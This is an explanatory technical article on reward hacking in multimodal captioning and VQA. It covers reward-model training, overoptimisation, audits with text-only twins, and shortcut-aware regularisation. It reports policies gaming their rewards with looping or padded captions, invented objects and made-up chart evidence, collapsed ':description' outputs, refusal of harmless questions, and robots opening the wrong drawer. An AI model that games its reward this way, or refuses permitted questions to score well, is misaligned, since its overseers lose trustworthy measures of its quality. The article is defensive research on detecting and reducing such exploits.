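# Defending multimodal reward models against reward hacking: regularisation and adversarial evaluation in captioning and visual question answering

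## How a vision-language model is trained on a learned reward, and how it exploits one

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and generates text in reply. Its standard tasks include image captioning, which is describing a picture, and visual question answering (VQA), which is answering a question about one. Developers often finish training such a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates captions or answers, an automatic scorer grades them, and each update makes the highly graded ones more likely. The grade only approximates what people want, so training sometimes produces text that earns a high grade but describes the picture badly, a failure called reward hacking. Reward regularisation counters it by changing the scorer so that its grades depend less on features a model can exploit. Adversarial evaluation searches for inputs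 that the scorer or the trained model gets wrong.

Captions are harder to grade than answers to visual questions. A question such as "What colour is the frisbee?" has a short answer that a program can compare with a stored one. A photograph has many correct descriptions, and each leaves something out.

### The three training stages

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) carried reinforcement learning from human feedback over from text to images in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They trained their model, LLaVA-RLHF, in three stages.

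Training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A vision encoder turns the image into feature vectors, a linear layer maps these into a language model's word embedding space, and developers train the combined model on example conversations about images. The resulting model can already caption images and answer questions about them, but it also hallucinates, meaning it asserts things the image does not support.

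The second stage produces the reward model, a network that gives a score to an image, a prompt and a response. Sun and colleagues showed crowdworkers an image, a conversation and two candidate responses, and asked which response had fewer hallucinations. In case of a tie, the workers chose the more helpful one. Ten thousand such comparisons cost about $3,000. The reward model began as a copy of the SFT model, with a linear layer added to turn the representation of the last token into a single number. For each comparison, training then reduces the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a statistical model of paired comparisons:

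L = −log σ( r(I, x, y⁺) − r(I, x, y⁻) )

Here I is the image, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred, and y⁻ is the other response. The score is r, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which converts a difference in scores into the probability that the annotator prefers y⁺.

In an invented example, a photograph shows a brown dog asleep on a grey sofa beside a closed laptop. One response reads "A brown dog sleeps on a grey sofa beside a closed laptop", while the other wrongly places the dog "beside its owner". The annotator picks the first. If the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability is about 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.31, the loss rises to 1.17, and training pushes the preferred response's score up relative to the other more than twice as hard. Adding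 ten to both scores would not change the loss, because the formula uses only their difference. The formula also leaves out the annotator's reason for the choice, so any feature that separates preferred from rejected responses across the dataset can lower the loss, whether it is agreement with the image or a habit of phrasing.

In the third stage, the vision-language model becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning trains. It writes responses to new images and prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores, usually after subtracting a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. Sun and colleagues used PPO. Much of the newer work on images uses GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and rates each one relative to the others. Best-of-N selection takes less compute because it skips this stage. It samples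 N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model.

### Kinds of reward

Captions can also be scored with automatic metrics, which are older than preference-trained reward models and use a formula to compare a caption with human-written reference captions. BLEU and ROUGE count shared word sequences. CIDEr also compares word sequences but gives common ones less weight. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that a parser extracts from the captions.

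Developers can also prompt a general vision-language model to act as the grader, called a VLM judge. In *VCap* (2026), a frozen judge receives the image, a reference caption and the generated caption, lists the problems it can confirm, and returns whole-number scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality.

Rule-based answer checks compare the output with a known answer or a required format. Sun and colleagues added one for yes/no and multiple-choice questions that penalises departures from the stored answer. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to captions. A language model answers multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone, and the share of correct answers is the caption's reward.

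Preference-trained reward models and VLM judges are learned rewards because their scores come from trained weights, and nobody can list in advance the features that affect those scores. Caption metrics and plain answer checks are fixed rules. CapRL's reward is a hybrid because a language model reads the caption before the final, exact comparison. Policies also exploit fixed rules, and some of the clearest evidence of exploitation involving images comes from those cases.

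### Two requirements for a reward

Reward hacking in captioning is older than today's vision-language models. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, used an early form of the same reinforcement learning to maximise caption metrics directly. They wanted a metric to give high scores to captions that people consider good, and only to those.

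SPICE meets the first requirement. In its original evaluation, it correlated strongly with human ratings and ranked human captions above those of the competing systems on COCO, a standard captioning benchmark. But when Liu and colleagues trained a captioner to maximise SPICE, it produced long, looping sentences. For a photograph of a fire truck, the caption began "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street" and went on adding streets and buses until it broke off. SPICE reduces a sentence to a graph of objects and relations and compares that graph with one built from the reference captions, so grammar and repetition barely affect the score. *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (Elhagry and Kadaoui, 2021) adds that SPICE tolerates duplicate entries in the graph. SPICE therefore fails the second requirement, because the looping captions score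 well but people dislike them.

A correlation study tests the first requirement on captions that people or ordinary models have already written. Reinforcement learning tests the second over everything the policy can write, most of which no correlation study has covered. CIDEr also passes the first test and fails the second. It penalises captions that are too short and gives common phrases little weight, so a policy trained on it may pad a short caption with filler. Elhagry and Kadaoui cite the example "a little girl holding a cat in a of a".

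Liu and colleagues' remedy was to add SPICE and CIDEr together with equal weight, under the name SPIDEr. Raters judged captions for 492 images, and the model trained on SPIDEr produced 4 percentage points more acceptable captions than a model trained on a blend of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE. The second model had the higher score on every one of those four metrics. (Pure SPICE did so badly that they left it out of this rating study.)

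Training maximises a score called the proxy reward, which stands in for the true quality that people want. The second requirement gives a working definition of reward hacking as a rise in the proxy reward while true quality stays the same or falls. Nobody can measure true quality perfectly, so researchers check the proxy against an oracle, a stronger but still fallible measure such as human raters, known answers or a better judge.

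### Why images make the problem worse

A reward model for captions or answers has to check text against an image, and the image is harder to use. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) note that an image holds a lot of fine detail while a response holds only a few dozen words, and that training tends to pick up the easier features first. The reward model may therefore score the wording and neglect the image. When Li and colleagues removed the images from test sets that resembled the training data, reward models trained with images lost only 2.8 percentage points of accuracy on average.

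The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model and inherits its visual errors, which makes the problem worse. If the SFT model mistakes a shadow for a cat, a reward model built from it may well fail to penalise a caption that mentions the cat. In Sun and colleagues' first experiments, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's responses, so they gave it human-written captions to check the responses against.

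Answer checks avoid this weakness, but they give the same mark to a policy that reads a chart and one that correctly guesses the figure from the wording of the question. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards as a lossy compression of what people want, in which many different behaviours receive the same score. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a reward has to take little compute to run at training scale, so developers tend to score what is easy to verify, such as a keyword, a format or a matching string.

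### The forms that hacking takes

The photograph of the sleeping dog can illustrate three forms of reward hacking that recur in captioning. The first is unsupported detail, as in "A brown dog sleeps on a grey sofa beside a closed laptop, while a cup of coffee steams on the windowsill," when the photograph shows no cup. A scorer that favours detailed descriptions but is poor at checking them against the image will grade this caption above the accurate one.

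Real cases can be hard to judge. One of Sun and colleagues' test questions asks where a photograph was taken, and the reference answer infers an airport in Houston from a sign welcoming visitors to the city. LLaVA-RLHF named the baggage claim of George Bush Intercontinental Airport, which Sun and colleagues present as the more helpful answer. But Houston has more than one airport, so if the sign names only the city, the model was guessing which airport it was.

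Padding adds length without adding information: "The image shows a dog. The dog is brown, and it is on a sofa. The sofa, which is grey, has a brown dog on it, creating a calm and cosy scene." Every statement about the objects is true. But padding and unsupported detail tend to occur together, since each extra sentence can introduce an error, and Sun and colleagues observed more hallucinations in wordier outputs. *CCCaption* (2026) likewise lists excessive length and severe hallucination among the problems reinforcement learning has caused in captioning.

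Evasive brevity is the opposite exploit. A caption such as "An animal indoors" contains nothing false but omits nearly everything in the image. A reward that penalises errors more than omissions encourages such captions. *BalCapRL* (2026) reports that, without a control on length, the trained captioner wrote shorter captions than the model it started from, possibly to avoid hallucinations, and its score on one measure of detailed captioning fell.

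The direction in which a policy drifts depends on the reward. Xing and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model against two learned scorers. With a reward model called UnifiedReward, captions shrank throughout training until the policy wrote only ":description". With a general vision-language model as judge, captions grew into long passages that had little to do with the image. Xing and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to UnifiedReward's training data, which included many short captions from image-generation datasets. This is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the reward model on other data. Their own question-answering reward encourages longer captions, because a longer caption is more likely to contain the answer to any given question. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended that reward to video and added a term that limits length; without this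 term, more than 30% of responses ran on until they were cut off.

Two further forms, refusal and fabricated visual evidence, occur mainly in VQA. Yao and colleagues trained models on a mix of harmless and risky questions, with a reward that scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured declining to answer. The policies learned to refuse harmless questions as well. In fabricated visual evidence, the policy supports an answer by citing something that is not in the picture. The answer may still be correct. In one of Yao and colleagues' chart questions, the policy gave the right number but made up the chart reading behind it. A reward for visual evidence that is verified by keyword is easy to exploit in this way, because the policy can name an object whether or not the picture contains it.

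### Overoptimisation

Training on an imperfect reward can still help at first, because a higher score often goes with better text. Later, the policy produces text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and the score stops tracking quality. Overoptimisation is the stretch of training in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on text alone. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxies on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the score of the large "gold" model. That score rose, reached a peak and declined. With d as the square root of the KL divergence,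 a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-N selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on properties of the proxy, such as its size. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. In the second, the score declines more gently and reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. A graph of the proxy reward alone would not show the peak.

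Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting outputs with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of each apparent gain is real, so true quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, and concluded that the noise must break these assumptions or that some other mechanism was at work. Systematic errors like those SPICE makes about repetition would cause such a decline.

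More preference data postpones the peak, though slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which by this law supports about twice the divergence and about 1.4 times the gain. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which were again on text and used best-of-N selection and a related reweighting of samples instead of full reinforcement learning.

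There is less evidence for tasks with images. Yao and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on their refusal-friendly reward. The proxy reward rose through training, while a much larger vision-language model, acting as oracle, rated the model's answers increasingly worse than the SFT baseline's. The gap reached almost one point on a ten-point scale. The ratings did not improve even early in training, presumably because the reward favoured worse answers from the start. On chart questions, a reward for format alone grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew 1.1-fold. Both rewards were fixed rules rather than learned models.

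Xing and colleagues' run with UnifiedReward is the closest match for a learned reward under full reinforcement learning. They tested captions by having a text-only model answer benchmark questions from them, and average accuracy fell from 39.9% before training to 38.4% after it. On chart questions, accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.9%. Captions that consisted only of ":description" could hardly have scored so well, so these figures presumably come from before the final collapse. The run with the general model as judge ended at an average of 42.5%, higher than before training, even though its captions rambled.

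## Checking a reward model before using it

Before training a policy on a reward model, developers can find many of the reward model's weaknesses with a set of preference pairs and a few extra scoring runs. The usual test is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Guessing would get 50%. A reward model can have high accuracy and still barely use the image, or overrate a particular kind of bad caption. Steps 1 to 3 of the audit below follow the experiments of Li and colleagues on reward models that neglect the image. Step 4 comes from research on caption metrics.

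### Step 1: remove the image

Li and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on three public preference datasets. All three cover captioning and visual question answering, but their makers obtained the preferences in different ways:

- VLFeedback: GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision-language model, rated four responses to each of about 79,000 prompts.
- POVID: the makers inserted hallucinations into good answers to about 16,000 prompts, and the altered answers serve as the rejected ones.
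- RLHF-V: people corrected the errors in a model's answers to about 5,000 prompts, and the corrected versions are the preferred ones.

The quickest check is to score the test pairs again with the images removed. A more informative check is to train a text-only twin, a second reward model trained from the same starting weights on the same pairs, but without the images. The twin has no access to the images, so any accuracy above chance comes from the text. The table gives pairwise accuracy, in per cent, on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

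| | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Trained with images, tested without | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| Text-only twin | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

The twin's accuracy was within two percentage points of the full reward model's on every dataset, so 87% accuracy on RLHF-V is very weak evidence that a reward model can check a caption against a picture.

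Some of the twin's success may be legitimate. A caption in which a dog reads a newspaper is probably wrong whatever the photograph shows, and that kind of common sense should work on any dataset. A text-only shortcut, meaning a pattern in the wording that predicts the preferred response without the image, may hold only in the dataset where the reward model learned it. Testing on other data helps to distinguish common sense from shortcuts.

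### Step 2: test on other datasets

Li and colleagues tested each reward model, images included, on all three datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the others. The model trained on POVID made no mistakes on POVID but scored slightly below chance on RLHF-V.

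VLFeedback, by far the largest of the three datasets, gave the best transfer, but its size is not the main reason. When Li and colleagues cut it to 3,000 prompts, fewer than RLHF-V has, average accuracy on the other two datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

The same failure can occur when the policy drifts during reinforcement learning. However, a drop in performance between datasets is not enough to identify the cause. GPT-4V and human correctors may judge responses by different criteria, in which case no reward model could agree with both.

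### Step 3: split the test set by the text-only twin

To isolate the shortcut, Li and colleagues take a dataset that neither the reward model nor its twin trained on, and divide the pairs according to whether the twin judges them correctly. They call the resulting measure Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD):

SFD = (accuracy where the twin is right) − (accuracy where the twin is wrong)

SFD is the full reward model's accuracy, with images, on the pairs its text-only twin gets right, minus its accuracy on the pairs the twin gets wrong. Suppose two reward models are trained on the same data by different methods, so that one twin serves for both. On a new set of 400 pairs, the twin gets 240 right and 160 wrong. Reward model A gets 216 of the 240 right (90%) and 80 of the 160 (50%), so its SFD is 40 points. Reward model B gets 188 of the 240 right (78%) and 108 of the 160 (68%), so its SFD is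 about 11 points. Both are right on 296 of the 400 pairs (74%), so ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish them, even though model A does no better than guessing when the wording misleads.

The real reward models resembled model A. Over the six combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. Finer images did not cure this: raising the maximum number of image patches from six to twelve barely lowered it. (Li and colleagues also put the twin to work during training, where it shows which pairs deserve more weight.)

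Part of any SFD probably reflects how difficult the pairs are, because a pair with a glaring error is easier for both models to judge. Even a reward model that uses no shortcuts might therefore have an SFD somewhat above zero. This makes SFD safer for comparing reward models on the same split than for setting a pass mark.

### Why balancing length is not enough

Length is the best-known shortcut in preference data, and the obvious remedy is to balance the pairs so that the preferred response is longer in half of them. In Li and colleagues' training data, the preferred response was longer in 31.5% of POVID pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. POVID's length bias is the opposite of RLHF-V's, which may partly explain why the POVID model did so badly on RLHF-V.

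But length can explain only part of the twins' accuracy. On POVID, always picking the shorter response would be right at most 68.5% of the time, while the twin was right 99.5% of the time. On VLFeedback, always picking the longer response would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 85.4% for the twin. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets for length, the twins' accuracy fell only slightly.

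Balancing breaks the link between one feature and the label but leaves all the other links in place. POVID has a subtler link, because inserting hallucinations into a good answer often adds description that the question did not ask for. If the question is what the dog is lying on, a rejected answer might be "a grey sofa, with a cup of coffee nearby". A reward model can learn to penalise the irrelevant clause without checking for the cup. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded both responses in one such pair, neither the full reward model nor its twin scored the better answer higher. Someone could edit this pattern out of POVID too, but only after noticing it, and large datasets probably contain many that nobody has noticed.

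### Step 4: change the wording and the image

A perturbation test edits a caption or an image so that the correct result is known in advance. The score should fall if the edit makes the caption worse and stay the same if the caption is as good as before. Most of the published tests concern reference-free caption metrics, which compare a caption with the image rather than with human-written captions. Developers can use the same edits to test a reward model or a VLM judge.

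The most widely used of these metrics is CLIPScore. It uses CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space, and scores a caption by the cosine similarity between its vector and the image's. In *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023) tested CLIPScore alongside PAC-S, a refinement of it, and UMIC, which uses a different network trained to tell human captions from similar but incorrect ones. They turned the questions and answers of a VQA dataset into captions, so that a true caption and a false one might differ in a single word. Each metric failed to rank the true caption higher in about 46% of cases, compared with 15.4% for people given the same choice.

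More specific edits showed where the metrics go wrong:

- Negation: all three metrics ranked a false, negated caption above the true one in 41% to 44% of cases.
- Word order: CLIPScore failed to rank a caption above a scrambled copy of itself in 34% of cases, and UMIC in 9%.
- Number of objects: CLIPScore's average, on a rescaled range, rose from 0.449 for captions naming one object in the image to 0.561 for captions naming three. Scrambled captions with three objects (0.540) also beat well-formed ones with two (0.512).
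- Nonsense about a visible object: for a photograph of a giraffe on brown grass, "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736 and the correct caption 0.405.

A caption that names more objects covers more of the scene, so a higher score is reasonable up to a point. But CLIPScore would also reward a policy for a jumbled list of the objects in the picture.

Those captions named different objects, whereas *ContextRef* (Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) tested plain repetition. The study altered 204 descriptions of images on Wikipedia in ten ways, each of which ought to lower the score. Some of the metrics it tested used similarity, as CLIPScore does, and others used likelihood, the average log-probability that a vision-language model assigns to each token of the description. Repeating the whole description almost always raised the likelihood scores, because text that has just appeared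 is easy to predict. In a held-out sample of about 40 descriptions, a CLIP-based metric lowered the score of 66% of the repeated ones, while a likelihood metric called Frozen lowered none. When the words were scrambled instead, Frozen lowered every score and the CLIP-based metric lowered 68%.

Most of these metrics correlated with human ratings at around 0.4, so correlation alone would not have revealed either weakness. Kreiss and colleagues then fine-tuned the two metrics on the altered descriptions together with the human ratings. After this, the CLIP-based metric detected every repetition, while Frozen still detected none. The CLIP-based metric's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.36 to 0.30.

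*Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether edits that should make no difference change the scores given by CLIPScore, PAC-S, UMIC, a learned metric called FLEUR and a language model acting as judge. Turning the image upside down raised scores by 6% to 8%. Moving the main object from the top left to the bottom right raised them by 7% to 9%, and rotating the image by ten degrees shifted them by 4% to 6%. Small changes of phrasing, such as calling the same bed "African" or "American", also moved the scores. People compared 480 pairs of original and edited versions and found both versions acceptable in 97.3% of the pairs. Subtracting an estimate of each item's sensitivity from its score roughly halved the effect of the edits.

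A policy cannot change the input image, but it chooses the adjectives in its captions and can exploit a metric that is sensitive to them. If an edit raises the score of every caption for an image by the same amount, GRPO's relative scoring cancels the shift. Uneven shifts are more harmful. Harmless edits reversed the order of two captioning systems, whose average scores differed by 0.7%, in up to 37% of cases.

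Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Fooling the LVLM Judges* that superficial changes to an image can also inflate the scores that VLM judges give when they rate generated images against their prompts.

### What the public benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks supply ready-made preference pairs for comparing reward models from different developers. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, assembled 1,250 pairs, of which 749 concern hallucination, 318 reasoning and 183 general requests. For the hallucination and general pairs, they ran four small vision-language models over a large pool and kept only the pairs that all four misjudged. Human checks then cut these from 3,785 to 932.

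Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filtering models, scored 28% on VL-RewardBench, far below chance, because the benchmark consists largely of pairs it had already misjudged. GPT-4o scored 65.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 67.2%. On pairs drawn at random from the same sources, Gemini models exceeded 95%. A VL-RewardBench score therefore measures accuracy on hard cases, not how often a judge errs in ordinary use. The errors were mostly perceptual. GPT-4o mini misjudged 68% of the pairs that depended on whether an object was present, and this kind of error lets a policy gain reward by inventing details.

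*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a broader set of 5,211 pairs covering correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and VQA. Its annotators counted major omissions as errors, so "this is a photo of a person" would fail as a detailed caption. The best judges of the time reached 72% accuracy overall. The top accuracy was 87% on VQA pairs with short answers, but 63.5% on the correctness of long responses, most of them captions. Yasunaga and colleagues tested only general models prompted to judge, not reward models trained on preferences.

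Stronger models have since replaced those judges. *Learning What Matters* (April 2026) lists VL-RewardBench scores of 73.0% for Skywork-VL-Reward and 50.2% for MM-RLHF-Reward, two open reward models with 7 billion parameters each. Skywork-VL-Reward thus beat the 2024 version of GPT-4o, although most general models of its size had scored below chance. Much larger models are now available as judges and may score higher. However, *ViLBench* (2025) compared vision-language models as reward models on several benchmarks and found that the more capable ones did not always give better rewards.

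Newer benchmarks change the format or the subject. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduced a test in which people rank eight responses to each of 240 prompts, which is closer to what GRPO needs than a single pair. *Omni-Reward* (2025) tests whether a reward model can apply a criterion stated in words. For video, *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) uses responses that average 1,143 tokens, compared with 133 and 104 in two earlier benchmarks. It takes a majority vote over repeated judgements because the order of the responses tends to affect which one a judge favours. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a medical benchmark, Med-RewardBench.

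VL-RewardBench draws some of its pairs from VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, so part of the benchmark resembles the training data of any reward model trained on these datasets. Such a model can judge many of those pairs correctly from the wording alone. Running its text-only twin on the benchmark would show how accurate it can be without the images.

### Whether accuracy predicts resistance to optimisation

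There is some evidence that a judge's VL-RewardBench score predicts how much it helps when used to select answers. Li, Wei and colleagues had six judges each choose the best of eight answers to questions from MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level exam questions with images. Judges with higher VL-RewardBench scores improved accuracy more, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.91 for the two models that wrote the answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, the accuracy of one of these models rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. But six judges are few, and choosing among eight samples puts little optimisation pressure on a reward. Some of VL-RewardBench's pairs also come from MMMU-Pro, and a judge able to solve exam questions would do well on both measures.

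Accuracy on the home dataset is a poor guide even to how well a reward model selects responses. Li and colleagues used their three standard reward models to pick the best of 64 responses from a vision-language model, with GPT-4o rating the results. The POVID model, which had perfect accuracy on its home dataset, lowered the score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended answers about images, from 73.3 without selection to 69.6. The VLFeedback model, which had transferred best to other datasets, brought the largest gain on all three test sets. However, transfer accuracy did not predict the full ranking, since the RLHF-V model did worse than the POVID model on one test set despite transferring better.

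The most direct test under full reinforcement learning with a visual reward comes from robotics. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained simulated robot arms to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a reward model that scores camera frames of an attempt at a task. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When the simulator's own record of task completion served as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

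Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, however, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. These made up about 17% of the failures. In most of the others the robot made little progress, and successes beat those about 91% of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average:

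0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

The easy failures obscured the hard ones. A caption benchmark full of glaring errors could likewise hide a reward model's tendency to favour plausible invented details.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises the average reward r minus a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy is the starting policy with each output's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. When the penalty is strong, so that the policy moves only a little, a type of output becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over all outputs it competes with, even if good outputs score higher. On the drawer task, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together. Both successes and wrong-drawer failures became more common.

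This rule uses only the starting policy's outputs, so it can be used to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube was there. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would increase decoy stacks in one of three arrangements. The share of decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

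The rule predicted the result correctly in all nine of their training studies, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. The nine studies share two tasks, so they are not independent. They also compared the rule with accuracy on a larger set of runs, in which the policy could only choose among fixed noise patterns. On the drawer task, the gap between the average reward of wrong-drawer failures and the overall average reward correlated at 0.80 with the change in those failures. Robometer's accuracy at telling successes from wrong-drawer failures correlated at only 0.10 with that change.

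The derivation is not specific to robots. As Luo and colleagues note, Shapira and colleagues had found the same condition for flattery in language models and confirmed its direction with best-of-N selection. To apply it to captions, a developer would sample captions from the SFT model, have people or a strong judge sort them by type of error, and compare the average reward of each type with the average for all captions of the same images. Suppose 30% of the captions are accurate and average a reward of 0.7, 20% contain an invented object and average 0.6, and 50% are vague and average 0.2. The reward model correctly ranks accurate captions first, but captions with invented objects also score above the overall average of 0.43, so the rule predicts that training will produce more invented objects as well. Luo and colleagues needed between 120 and 512 sampled attempts for such a check, compared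 with 5,040 for one training run.

The check covers only outputs that the starting policy already produces. An SFT model hardly ever writes ":description" as a whole caption, so sampling its captions would not have exposed the flaw in UnifiedReward that policy training revealed. Such exploits appear only when someone trains a policy against the reward.

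## Training the reward model to resist shortcuts

When an audit shows that a reward model scores the wording and neglects the picture, developers can try to clean the preference data, but they have to notice each misleading pattern first. They can also change the training so that a preference pair counts for less when its wording alone reveals which response was preferred. Li and colleagues did this using the text-only version of the reward model that had exposed the problem.

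### Shortcut-aware training

Shortcut-aware training runs two reward models side by side from the same starting weights. The main branch receives the image, the prompt and the two responses, and the text branch receives everything except the image. For each pair, both compute the usual Bradley-Terry loss: L for the main branch and L_t for the text branch. The two losses determine how much the pair counts, a weight that Li and colleagues call the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient (SFC):

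SFC = L_t / (L + L_t)

The main branch minimises the average of SFC × L over the training pairs, while the text branch goes on minimising its ordinary loss.

Two invented caption pairs for the photograph of the sleeping dog illustrate the weighting. In the first, the preferred caption mentions a closed laptop and the rejected one an open laptop. The wording gives no clue to which is preferred, and the text branch happens to favour the rejected caption, with a loss of 1.2 (a probability of 0.30 for the preferred one). The main branch has a loss of 0.2 (a probability of 0.82), so the weight is 1.2/1.4 = 0.86. In the second pair, the rejected caption ends in an irrelevant clause of the kind common in POVID. The text branch detects this pattern and has a loss of only 0.05. The main branch's loss is again 0.2, so the weight is 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. The first pair therefore counts more than four times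 as much as the second, although the main branch has the same loss on both.

The weight is smallest when the main branch is wrong and the text branch is right. For example, it is 0.04 when the main branch's loss L is 1.2 and the text branch's loss L_t is 0.05. Ordinary training would push the main branch hard to fit such a pair, most easily by learning the pattern in the wording. However, pairs that teach legitimate common sense also lose weight, because the text branch does not separate common sense from shortcuts.

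Li and colleagues detach the weight's gradients, so each update treats the weight as a constant scaling factor. Otherwise, because the weight shrinks as L grows, the gradient through it would partly reward the main branch for a larger loss. Developers discard the text branch after training, so scoring a caption takes the same compute as with an ordinary reward model, although training takes more.

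Li and colleagues also interpret the weight in terms of information. If the average losses approximate the remaining uncertainty about the label, the weight is roughly 1/(2 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of the uncertainty left after reading the text that the image removes. The weight is then about 0.5 when the image adds no information about the label and about 1 when it removes all the remaining uncertainty. This interpretation applies to averages, so the weight for a single pair can fall below 0.5, as in the second example.

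For reward models with 8 billion parameters, average accuracy over the six combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%, a loss one would expect, since the shortcuts work there. Shortcut-Failure Degradation, the gap in the reward model's accuracy between pairs the twin gets right and pairs it gets wrong, fell in all six combinations. Accuracy gains on unfamiliar data were smaller for models with 2 billion parameters (6.4 points) and 4 billion (6.8 points).

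The text branch can only detect patterns in text. This weighting would therefore not correct a reward model that, like CLIPScore, gives higher scores to captions naming more visible objects, because that shortcut depends on the image. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the text branch with a model of the shortcut in question, such as one that receives only the image's background, but they did not test this.

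### Selecting answers with the improved reward

Li and colleagues then repeated their best-of-64 test with the shortcut-aware reward models. The vision-language model InternVL2-8B generated the answers, and GPT-4o again rated the ones the reward models chose. Besides LLaVA-Bench, they used MM-Vet, which covers a range of visual skills, and MMHal-V, which checks for hallucination. Higher scores are better on all three.

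| Reward model used for selection | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, shortcut-aware | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, shortcut-aware | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, shortcut-aware | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Selecting answers with the standard RLHF-V reward lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.4 without selection to 39.9, whereas the shortcut-aware version raised it to 44.5. Shortcut-aware training did better than standard training in all nine comparisons, though some of the differences are tiny. With the POVID reward, selection lowered the LLaVA-Bench score after standard training and raised it negligibly after shortcut-aware training.

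The choice of preference data mattered at least as much as the new loss. The standard VLFeedback reward beat the shortcut-aware RLHF-V reward on all three tests, and beat the shortcut-aware POVID reward clearly on two of them. A developer who can get better preference pairs should probably do so before adding the weighting.

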